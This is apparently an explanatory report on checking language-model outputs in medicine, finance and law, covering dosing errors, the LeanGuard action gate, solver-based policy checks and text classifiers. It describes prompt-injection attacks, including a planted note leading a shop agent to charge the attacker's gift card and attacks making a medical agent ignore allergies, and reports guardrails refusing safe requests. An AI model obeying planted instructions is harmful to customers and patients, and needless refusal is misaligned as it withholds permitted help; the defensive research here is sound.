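Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because a bad phone line may garble every fact at once. With five facts at 99% accuracy each, the share of affected decisions must lie between 1%, if all the errors fall in the same conversations, and 5%, if no two ever do. The number of facts matters more than whether the errors are independent. Pennic (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* that a US health research agency selected UpDoc in September 2026 to build an autonomous agent for heart failure. Doctors treating heart failure commonly weigh blood pressure,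 weight, kidney function and several drugs. With ten facts, the same 99% accuracy would leave 9.6% of decisions with a wrong input if the errors were independent.

Many of these errors would be harmless. Recording 182 as 180, for example, will rarely change a dose. Errors are dangerous when they move a value across a threshold in the doctor's plan. A patient with a reading of 62 has low blood sugar and may need less insulin. If the model records 162, the code will treat the blood sugar as high and may raise the dose, even though it applies the plan correctly and stays within every limit.

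A 20% limit prevents one wrong reading from adding more than 8 units to a 40-unit dose. But if the model repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, perhaps because of the patient's accent, four 20% increases in a row will double the dose. With an increase every three days, that takes less than two weeks, so the plan also needs the doctor's absolute maximum.

### Catching a wrong fact before the code uses it

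Innolitics argues that if the dosing code is deterministic, the main risk from the language model is that it will extract or route the wrong facts. Builders can reduce that risk in several ways, each of which catches different errors.

The easiest way to catch these errors is to read the facts back to the patient: "I have 162 for this morning. Is that right?" Fixed code should produce this sentence from the stored record. If the model writes it from the conversation, the patient may confirm 62 while the record contains 162. If patients caught nine in ten errors this way, the error rate per fact would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of affected decisions from 4.9% to about 0.5%. Nine in ten is an assumption, and people who answer the same question every morning may start agreeing without listening.

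Range checks reject values that are impossible or very unlikely. They would catch a glucose reading of 1,620, or a reading of 9 from a patient whose meter uses different units, but not 162 in place of 62, since both are plausible. Comparing each value with the patient's recent readings would help, because an overnight jump from the 60s to 162 is worth checking.

Data from a device do not pass through the conversation. UpDoc accepts readings from connected meters and sensors. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes an app, cleared in September 2026, that adjusts injected insulin using data from a continuous glucose sensor. If devices supplied two of the five facts without error, the share of decisions with a wrong input would fall from 4.9% to 3.0%. The other three facts would still come from the patient, and a glucose sensor cannot detect whether someone feels dizzy or skipped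 an injection.

The system needs to stop and involve a person in cases the rules do not cover. UpDoc locks when a patient reports a symptom that is not in the doctor's protocol, and it tells the patient to seek medical attention. But if someone mentions chest pain in passing and the model fails to record it, the code does not trigger the lock. It would be safer for the code to require an explicit answer about symptoms at every check-in and to refuse to raise the dose without one. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians at hospitals using UpDoc are still double-checking the system.

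None of these measures prevents the model's reply from misstating the code's result. The code may compute 14 units, and the reply to the patient may contain 40. The simplest remedy is to have fixed code insert the number into a prepared sentence and display it. If the model must write the sentence, a validator can compare every number in it with the code's result.

### A gate on an agent's actions

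Insulin dosing suits this design because a doctor can write the whole decision down as a rule. Companies give many tasks that are too varied for that to agents, which are language models that act by sending structured requests, known as tool calls, to other software. A tool call might refund an order, place a trade or add a note to a legal file. Code can veto forbidden actions even though it cannot easily work out the right action in every case.

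*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents such a gate, built in Lean, the proof-checking language that Bhat and colleagues used for constrained decoding. In one example, a shop's agent is handling an exchange, and an attacker has planted a note in the data it reads, telling it to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The agent obeys and issues the call. LeanGuard intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's system, looks up the account, and denies the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card does not belong to the account.

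The decision uses three kinds of rule. Permits list the actions an agent may take at all, requirements add conditions such as "the customer owns this order", and forbids rule an action out. LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (every check ran without error).

The last condition means that missing or malformed data lead to a denial. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can require the agent to read a bill before requesting payment, or allow it to modify an order only once. LeanGuard records an approved call before sending it, so an agent that gets no response cannot simply repeat a payment. A customer's confirmation can be used only once, for a single action with the exact details the customer saw.

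Sankar and colleagues prove that this decision procedure matches the formal meaning of the rules for every policy and every history. An agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that LeanGuard has accurate information about the outside system and every consequential call passes through it. Lean checks the proofs when programmers build the policy, so the gate needs no new proof for each call.

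The proof assumes that software called an adapter reports the state of the database accurately, that the rules are correct, and that the customer's consent is recorded correctly. Here a language model drafted the rules from written policies and people corrected them by hand, a process with its own errors. In the customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes got the consent wrong, for example by losing a limit that the customer had placed on the payment. This is the extraction problem again, because an approval can be valid in the record without matching what the customer agreed to.

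### What the gate stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Five small and medium-sized open models attempted each task. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs, compared with none when it was in place. LeanGuard is designed to send only the calls it has allowed, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

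The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 68.9% when it only refused forbidden calls. When it also gave the agent the rule that had failed and a suggestion for what to do, the share was 70.9%, and the remaining difference from the unguarded agents could be chance. The drop was largest on the shop tasks, at about 8 points even with this feedback, perhaps partly because one of the shop rules was stricter than the written policy.

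A language model acting as judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of the guarded runs, down from 9.7% without the gate. Some of these were the judge's mistakes, because it had no access to facts that LeanGuard had checked. Others were real violations that the formal policy had no rule against, such as agents transferring customers to a human too early.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search that looks for a permitted version of a denied call and proves that the policy allows it. They ran it on recorded denials, so no agent received its suggestions. Of the 252 denials that a different value could have fixed, it repaired 88, mostly by changing a refund's destination to the original payment method. In medicine or finance, such repairs can hide a misunderstanding, as the constraint did when it turned a dose of 500 into 50. The search tries only edits that preserve the user's intent,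 but a person has to define those edits.

A second test used prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take over an agent with planted instructions. In a direct attack the instructions are in the user's request, and in an indirect one they are hidden in material the agent reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. This drop was uneven across domains, as the results for four of them show.

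| Domain | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |

In this test the agents were allowed to read records but not to change anything. The telecoms tasks rarely needed changes, so they were unaffected. In finance and law, agents could not place a trade or write a case note, whether the request came from an attacker or a customer. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard blocked even patient registration. The zeros for finance and law are therefore little evidence of how a system that has to do useful work would perform. A bank would need to write rules that allow legitimate trades and then measure both columns again.

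Across all the domains tested, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, but it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user. In the medical domain, direct attacks designed to make the agent ignore a patient's allergy still worked 26.4% of the time, and those designed to make it recommend an expensive drug worked 37.0% of the time.

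## Checking free text against rules written in logic

LeanGuard can block an agent's calls because they are structured data, but it cannot check a sentence the agent writes to a customer. To check a sentence against a policy, a system has to translate both into logic. This step, called formalisation, happens once for the policy and again for every answer, and language models usually do most of it.

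### Two translations and a solver

Before the system goes live, a language model reads the policy document and writes variables, such as a customer's monthly debt, and rules that relate them. Experts can then correct the rules. Whenever the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the exchange into the same variables and separates the facts the answer assumes from the claim it makes.

A program called an SMT solver does the rest. Given formulas about numbers and true-or-false values, it either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist, though on difficult arithmetic it may run out of time. Call the rules *M*, the facts *P* and the claim *C*. The solver looks for a situation that satisfies

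*M* ∧ *P* ∧ ¬*C*,

meaning that the rules and the facts hold and the claim is false. If there is no such situation, the claim follows from the policy, and the verdict is "proved". The solver also runs the search with *C* in place of ¬*C*. If that search finds nothing, the policy contradicts the claim. If both searches find something, the claim is undetermined, because it could be true or false depending on a fact that the answer leaves out.

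Two problems can arise before the solver reaches any of these verdicts. The text may be too ambiguous for the system to choose one translation, or the facts may contradict the rules. Every claim follows logically from a contradiction, so a careful system checks for contradictions first.

### A loan at 45% of income

Suppose a lender's policy reads, "Debt above 43% of income needs a loan officer's approval." A formalisation could use two amounts in dollars per month, *debt* and *income*, and three true-or-false variables, *needsOfficer*, *officerApproved* and *loanApproved*. It would have two rules:

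- *needsOfficer* is true exactly when *debt* > 0.43 × *income*.
- If *loanApproved* and *needsOfficer* are both true, *officerApproved* is true.

The words "exactly when" rule out any other reason for a loan below 43% to need an officer, while the English leaves that possibility open. Someone at the lender has to confirm the narrower reading.

A customer owes $2,250 a month and has a monthly income of $5,000, so their debt-to-income ratio is 45%. The result of the rule check depends on what the chatbot writes.

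| Chatbot's answer | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "No officer has approved your loan, but it is approved." | Contradicted | At 45%, the rules allow no approved loan without an officer |
| "Your loan is approved." | Undetermined | An officer may or may not have approved it |
| "You need an officer's approval." | Proved | $2,250 is more than 43% of $5,000, which is $2,150 |

A system that blocks only contradictions would send the undetermined answer, even though the chatbot may have promised a loan that no officer has seen. The application should therefore release only proved answers. Even if the chatbot added that an officer had approved, the solver could not prove that the loan is approved, because under the policy an officer's approval is necessary but not sufficient. The chatbot could instead write, "We can't approve your loan unless an officer does," which the solver can prove.

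Now suppose the lender means net income, and the customer earns $6,500 before tax and takes home $5,000. The chatbot writes, "You earn $6,500 a month, so you don't need an officer's approval." The translating model sets *income* to 6,500. Since 43% of that is $2,795, more than the debt, the solver proves the claim. The proof is correct for that figure, so rechecking it would not reveal that the statement is false. Describing the variable as "monthly income after tax" would make the mistake less likely. Taking the figure from payroll records would avoid this part of the translation.

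### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, has sold a checker of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how it works and report its test results in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

To translate a policy, the service splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. If the logic is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. The service then merges variables whose descriptions are similar. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Because that many are hard to check by eye, the service flags contradictory rules, displays each rule in templated English, and uses the solver to generate test cases for a person to judge.

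An and colleagues use a park's admission fees to show what the solver adds. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough.

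Two Claude models from 2025, asked to judge the answer, calculated a price of $35.75 and accepted the answer. Both assumed that credits would not help because using them would shrink the discount. The solver found that $15 of credits, bought for $9, lowers the total to about $35.34. It returned "Satisfiable", Amazon's term for undetermined, because the senior can get in with credits but not without them. Newer models may well get this sum right, but the solver checks every combination that the rules allow.

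To reduce translation errors, the service produces three translations of each answer, and the solver compares them by meaning. A translation supports a reading of the answer if it is consistent with the reading's facts and implies that those facts lead to the reading's claim. A reading's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. By default, unless all three agree, the service reports an ambiguous translation and shows a situation in which two of them differ. This helps only when the models make different mistakes. If all three translate "income" as gross income, the score is 1.0 and the false statement about the loan passes.

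The AWS documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. A "Valid" verdict, Amazon's term for proved, covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, the claim that a student can hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note might be found "Valid" if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The checks work only in English and do not protect against prompt injection. They return findings but do not block answers, so the customer's application has to hold back the unproved ones.

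### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "mathematically rigorous guarantees". AWS repeated the "up to 99% accuracy" claim to finance, healthcare and legal customers in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS's longer launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define the figure or name a test set.

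The nearest published number is the 99.4% "soundness" that An and colleagues report, which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This is a measured rate, whereas under the definition given earlier, a single wrong approval makes a guardrail unsound.

An and colleagues built their benchmark from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents, with answers that hold only under stated conditions. They turned some correct answers into wrong ones by removing a condition, negating the claim or merging contradictory answers. This gave 377 valid cases and 186 invalid ones, including 14 questions that the documents do not answer. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions.

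The checker approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. It withheld approval from 548 answers that were not valid and 962 that were. The 99.4% figure comes from dividing the 10 wrong approvals by all 1,689 decisions, which gives an error rate of 0.6%. Divided by the 179 approvals, the rate is 5.6%, so about one "Valid" verdict in 18 was wrong. The checker approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%.

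A checker can score well on this kind of soundness by approving very few answers. One that approved 30 of these answers at random and rejected the rest would also make about ten wrong approvals and score 99.4%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, so they also report the share of valid answers approved. The results for other settings show how much of the improvement came from approving fewer answers.

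| Method | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, all three translations agree | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Solver, two of three agree | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three of three agree | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. The remaining approvals were only slightly more reliable, and those from the judge, which used no formal logic, were almost as reliable.

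An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one of them is to get a wrong approval. This is a fair point, and a chatbot that is usually right would also make the approvals more reliable. Suppose 95% of its answers are correct and the checker performs as it did on the benchmark. Out of 10,000 answers, it would approve about 1,420 correct ones and 9 wrong ones. The other 8,570 or so would need revising or a person's attention. This assumes that a chatbot's real mistakes are as easy to catch as the benchmark's artificial ones, which An and colleagues say they have yet to test.

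The solver proves each of its results, and it did so for the ten wrong approvals too. Those errors came from a translation, or perhaps from the benchmark's own labels. The 99% is the success rate of the whole process on one test set, and a bank with different documents cannot assume it will get the same rate.

### Errors in the policy itself

The policies in that benchmark came from the language model without human corrections. An and colleagues also tried the checker on Ryanair's customer service policy before and after people spent several hours correcting its formal version. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The result is encouraging, but the corrected version approved only 20 answers, and a checker whose approvals are wrong 10% of the time would get 20 in a row right about one time in eight. The people making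 the corrections also had access to about two thirds of the test cases.

The corrections show what automatic translation misses. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The model had translated the general rule without its exceptions, so the rule contradicted them and the checker flagged a correct answer as impossible. Other gaps were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one, which only the airline can decide.

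A wrong rule is harder to notice when it doesn't contradict anything. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* works through a car insurer's guidelines, which exclude drivers with "more than 2 major violations". The rule the service extracted omits the word "major" and accepts a driver if and only if the driver has two violations or fewer, so the solver could prove that a driver with three minor violations is unacceptable. Taken alone, the rule would also accept a driver with two violations and five at-fault accidents, whom the guidelines exclude. AWS warns that rule extraction is probabilistic and strongly recommends editing the results.

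Because the checker leaves so many answers unproved, An and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could use its findings to revise them. With policies from six businesses, the share of answers that passed rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Repeated revision could in principle produce bad answers that pass the check, but a test on the 14 unanswerable questions was fairly reassuring. After up to ten rounds, the checker had approved an answer to one of them, compared with nine for a panel of three language-model judgments and all 14 for a single judge. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so a customer whose answer needs three rounds may wait most of a minute.

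### Probabilities, program code and Lean proofs

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) translates text into probabilities instead of definite facts. The system gives a language model a statement such as "the response gives harmful instructions" and reads off the probabilities *q<sub>T</sub>* and *q<sub>F</sub>* that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False". The statement's probability is then *q<sub>T</sub>*/(*q<sub>T</sub>* + *q<sub>F</sub>*). A program called ProbLog combines these probabilities according to the policy's rules. If a rule requires both a harmful request and harmful instructions, with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the rule's probability is their product, 0.63. A probability above 0.5 triggers a refusal or a rewrite.

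Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The unguarded model gave harmful help on 22.0% of the unsafe prompts. Using a language model as a judge reduced this to 6.0%, and PL-Guard reduced it to 0.5%, or one prompt. But PL-Guard refused or needlessly limited 14.4% of the safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge. Simply adding the policy to the prompt eliminated harmful help, but the model then refused 33.2% of the safe requests.

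These are measured rates, and another language model did the grading. The prompts tested general safety, such as whether a model will answer a harmless history question about violence, not lending or medical rules. ProbLog's arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are a model's estimates. The base model writes the final answer after the logic has run, and nothing checks that answer. The main benefit is that an auditor can see which statement led to a refusal.

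*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) replaces the solver with ordinary Python. The system turns a policy into narrow questions for small language models, exact functions that extract or count things, and code that combines the results. For the loan rule, a model might pick out each debt that the customer mentions, and the code would add them up. A second set of models then generates cases on which the program and the policy might give different verdicts, and the system revises the program to handle them. SCOPE had the highest average accuracy across four tasks, and its verdicts changed far less between runs than those of large reasoning models. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that they give up formal guarantees to cover policies that no solver accepts.

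*VERAFI* (2025), a finance agent, puts the formal rules into the model's prompt as guidance instead of checking the answer against them. This may improve the answer but doesn't guarantee that it follows the rules.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes the strongest claims. It proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms, in which Harmonic's Aristotle model would translate a firm's policies into Lean. Each trade an agent proposes would become a statement to prove, and would go ahead only if Lean accepted the proof. Rashie promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency".

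The design is reasonable for trades, which arrive as structured data, but the paper reports no test of how well it works. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Cedar, an AWS language for access permissions. The firm would measure translation errors in a future "shadow" phase by comparing Lean's results with the decisions of its compliance staff. Rashie argues that Aristotle repairs its own errors because Lean rejects faulty logic, but Lean cannot detect that a valid proof is about the wrong rule. If the policy limits a trade to 10% of the day's available capital and the translation uses 10% of total assets, Lean will accept the translation. Rashie does name the translation layer as the main vulnerability.

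### Whether anyone can check the translation

Kong and colleagues argue that a neural network should not replace an exact checker when the rules are precise, checking takes little computation and violations have serious consequences. More computing power does not make the network as reliable as the checker. One neural Sudoku solver generated 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and voted among them, but still broke the rules on about 10.5% of the harder puzzles. A better network would lower that figure, but the vote would still not identify which solutions were wrong. A checker can do that in microseconds by testing each row, column and box.

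The argument works well for Sudoku, where the rules are already formal. Free text must first be translated into logic, and *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) points out that adding a solver moves the possibility of error from the reasoning to the translation. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) likewise notes that a prover shows only that a conclusion follows from the formalisation it is given. A program cannot simply compare the formal version with the original, because ordinary language has no formal definition to compare against (*Symbolic Informalization*, 2026). Researchers have therefore tried several indirect checks.

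In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check a model's translation of a rule into logic by having the model translate it back into English and then into logic again. A solver compares the two formal versions. They tested this on two Texas legal codes, covering transportation and parks and wildlife. If the versions differ, there is an error in at least one of the steps, but they can also match when the first translation is wrong. For example, if the first step turns "income" into gross income, the English version will probably mention gross income too, and the two formal versions will agree. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even translations that pass the check should not be used in safety-critical systems without an expert's review.

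Clark and Katz check a model's translation of a sentence into logic with a hand-built grammar of English instead of a second model. The grammar derives the sentence's possible logical readings, and the system accepts the translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that they may have read different ones. When a reasoning program answered only the questions for which every translation had passed, it got 100% of them right on three standard benchmarks. But it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, and the benchmarks consist of simple, artificial sentences. A grammar can catch a missing "not" or a reversed "if", but it can't determine which income a lender means.

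Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, accept that a sentence may have several defensible translations and look for one that is safe to use. Their method generates many candidates, and a solver orders them from strictest to loosest. If a system will enforce the rule, the safe translation is strict enough to guarantee what the sentence requires, even if it also blocks some acceptable cases.

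The loan rule could mean that a customer may skip the officer when debt is at most 43% of net income, or when it is at most 43% of gross income. Net income is never higher than gross, so anyone who passes the net-income test also passes the gross-income test, and the lender can safely enforce the net-income test under either reading. The customer who owes $2,250 fails the net-income test but passes the gross-income test. Acar and Goldweber's method produces a formula, the "ambiguity residue", that describes exactly such cases, so the lender would know what question to settle.

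A language model judges each step from a stricter candidate translation to a looser one, and the result is guaranteed to be safe if the model never wrongly accepts a step. Experts judged 20 results on AWS security rules and found all of them safe, whereas taking the most popular translation was unsafe in 5 of the 20. In a further 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe results, but there may be more because they inspected by hand only the cases that another model had flagged. In practice, then, this method also provides a measured error rate rather than an unconditional guarantee, though the model's judgments are smaller and easier to inspect.

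### Terms such as "reasonable"

Some rules are hard to formalise even when the translator makes no mistake. An insurance policy may require customers to report a theft "within a reasonable time". Two hours is clearly reasonable and two years is not, but for delays in between, the answer depends on the circumstances, and a court decides if there is a dispute. Legal philosophers call such terms open-textured. AWS's guide for financial firms states that automated reasoning needs precisely defined rules and is unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment.

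A system can still process the word, most simply by adding a true-or-false variable, *reportedInReasonableTime*, which the translating model fills in. The solver may then prove that the insurer must pay, but the proof depends on the value the model assigned to the one point in dispute. Similarly, the car insurer's guidelines allow the company to ask for a medical report from drivers with conditions that "might affect" their ability to drive safely. A variable for that phrase would treat a medical judgment as an established fact.

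Replacing the word with a number, such as 30 days, makes the rule checkable but changes its meaning. A customer who spent six weeks in hospital might miss that deadline and still have acted reasonably. The number is safer if it can decide cases in only one direction, as in Acar and Goldweber's approach. If the insurer's lawyers agree that a report within three days is always reasonable, the system can accept those reports as on time and send every later one to a person. That person's decision can then be recorded under their name as a fact for the solver to use.

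Many legal rules need less judgment than this. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) formalised the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, focusing on matters such as income limits, residency and student status. They used a solver to test whether the agency's written explanations in 50 appeal cases were consistent with the law, and to identify the provisions in conflict when they were not. This is a weaker test than Amazon's "Valid", since an explanation can pass without giving enough grounds for the decision. A failure shows only that the stated reasons do not justify the decision. The applicant may still have been ineligible for a reason the agency did not give.

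## Screening finished answers with filters and classifiers

Most validators test the text of an answer directly, without translating it into logic. They use a fixed test, a text pattern, a trained classifier or a second language model. Only the fixed test gives a formal guarantee, and that guarantee covers only what the test literally checks.

### Exact checks and text patterns

An exact check tests something a program can decide without error, such as whether a record parses, whether the line items add up to the total, whether a currency code is on a list, or whether a banned phrase appears. If a broker bans the phrase "guaranteed return", no released answer will contain it, but "you can't lose money on this fund" will pass. A program can also look up whether a cited court case exists, but that lookup would not catch a real case cited for a legal standard it never set. *When Citations Mislead?*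 (2026) warns that this error, among others, can change a legal analysis while still sounding plausible.

A pattern describes the shape of a piece of text. A US Social Security number, for example, has three digits, two digits and four digits, often separated by hyphens. Patterns match exactly, but a hospital wants answers with no personal data, and much personal data has no fixed shape. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), patterns and a list of known names found 800 of 900 personal details in 100 documents, including every email address and phone number. All 100 misses were names of people not on the list, such as "Greta Fontaine". Tools that also used a trained model found all 900 details, but took 13 to 38 milliseconds per document instead of 0.2. *Hardening x402* (2026) found that in payment data, patterns detected card and bank account numbers nearly perfectly but detected no personal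 names.

Even identifiers can be hard to find in messy text. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports that pattern matching found 56% of ID numbers in one set of clinical notes, while a trained model found 90%. Results for a single tool vary widely. Presidio, an open-source detector, found everything in the *Redacting Personal Data* test but only 7% of the most sensitive details in the *REDACT* (2026) test, where two language models found 74% and 77%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on documents containing Social Security numbers. Presidio found 97% of them and Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. Buyers therefore need to test a detector on their own documents.

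In finance, *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) used patterns to look for invented figures in summaries of company reports and compared the results with human judgments.

| Type of invented claim | Example | Missed | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1.1% | 13.0% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 46.6% | 3.8% |
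| Claim without a number | "maintained stable debt levels" | 45.7% | 12.0% |

Leaving out the currency raised the miss rate from about 1% to nearly 50%. Most of the false flags on currency amounts were figures the model had copied correctly from the report. The comparison covers only 50 source texts and omits cases where the two human annotators disagreed, so the detector may do worse on the full range of summaries.

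### Classifiers and language models as judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each answer a score. The operator chooses the score above which the system blocks an answer. Lowering this threshold catches more bad answers but also blocks more good ones. A language model used as a judge receives written instructions and returns a verdict. Both can recognise wording that no pattern anticipates, but their error rates can only be measured, not guaranteed. The measured rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attempts to get harmful text past the validator, which will probably succeed more often.

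*CareGuardAI* (2026) includes a judge that rates medical answers from 1 to 5 for the risk that they contain fabrications. On 200 test samples, its AUROC was 77%, which means a randomly chosen fabricated answer would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. The judge was better at spotting invented medical mechanisms than at spotting errors that fit the context.

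A low rate of false flags is not enough to recommend a classifier, because one that never flags anything would have a rate of zero. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail wrongly flagged an average of 5.5% of acceptable text under one US state bar's rules for lawyers, and a tool called LLM Guard flagged none.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) compared five language models with physicians before choosing a judge for a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Across 6,853 physician-labelled cases, the models decided whether medical answers met criteria a physician might set. Llama 4 Maverick agreed with 96.3% of the physicians' "met" labels but only 44.6% of their "not met" labels, so as a validator it would miss more than half of the failures. GPT-5 caught 81.9% of the failures but wrongly rejected 29.9% of the criteria that physicians had marked as met.

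Overall agreement would have been a poor way to choose between them. Where the physicians agreed with one another, GPT-5 matched their verdict 71.8% of the time, while a program that always answered "met" would have matched it 85.2%. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-flag rate separately.

### HAIMEDA, a system for damage reports

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that combines several kinds of check. It helps a publicly appointed and sworn expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The reports are legally binding, and confidentiality duties prevent the expert from sending case files to an outside company. A small Llama model, further trained on 899 earlier reports, therefore drafts the chapters on a local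 computer.

Before the model writes anything, the system uses only logical rules to check that the input contains the facts the chapter needs. For a damage narrative, the input must include the device's category and either its type and serial number, or the party involved and a description of the damage. Otherwise, the system does not call the model.

After the model writes a draft, the system uses patterns to extract dates, identifiers and numbers from the draft and the source material, then compares them symbolically. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags a changed serial number. The system checks free text with a hybrid method. It applies rules to phrases, and for whole statements it combines word overlap with a neural network's estimate of how similar two sentences are in meaning. It looks for claims that the source does not support and facts that the draft leaves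 out. The expert reviews the discrepancies and signs off the report.

Sigloch and Benzmüller ran each component 100 times on material that included deliberately altered and incomplete text.

| What the system checks | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and numbers | Patterns | 83% | 90% |
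| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The patterns missed 17% of invented values. Comparing two serial numbers is exact, but the program must first find them in the text, and Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well the patterns cover the field. Whole statements are harder to check, because a false sentence can differ from a true one by a single word, as in "The pump shows water damage" and "The pump shows no water damage".

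The input check took less than 20 milliseconds on average, while the statement check took 16.6 seconds per chapter. Sigloch and Benzmüller's test material included correct statements, but they do not report precision (the share of flags that are right) or a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many correct statements HAIMEDA flags. In a small trial with one expert, three reports written with HAIMEDA took 30% less time on average than three written without it. Writing time halved, but the final review took twice as long. False alarms may have contributed to the longer review, but the trial did not measure their effect.

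### Why most flags can be false

False alarms matter because harmful answers are usually rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and that a validator catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It catches 95 harmful answers, misses 5, and flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 293 flags, or about a third, are right. In general, if a share *b* of answers is harmful, and the validator catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

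*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If a better language model produced only 10 harmful answers in 10,000, less than 5% of the same validator's flags would be correct. Fewer harmful answers would get through, but reviewers would see about 21 false alarms for each real problem and might start approving answers without reading them closely.

Ren's tests show this with Lynx, a language model built to detect fabricated content. Several models answered 2,989 questions using the correct passages from medical guidelines, Lynx checked the answers, and GPT-5 reviewed every flag. Depending on the model and its instructions, only 36% to 57% of the flags were right. Many of the wrong flags were on answers that were incomplete or declined to help but invented nothing. The model Ren chose for the assistant contradicted the passages or went beyond them in only about 3% of its answers.

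Ren also tried to estimate how many fabrications Lynx missed by having GPT-5 recheck 50 answers that Lynx had passed in each setup. The estimates were too erratic to establish the miss rate, partly because GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as fabricated when the three passages supplied did not contain it.

The same arithmetic applies to messages that patients send. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested tools on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 described a hazard. Keyword and pattern rules caught 10 of these and raised 32 false alarms. Of the messages the rules passed, 92.1% were harmless, barely more than the 91.8% of all messages that were harmless. A simple statistical classifier, set to be very sensitive, caught 160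 of the hazards but flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages.

### Block, repair or send to a person

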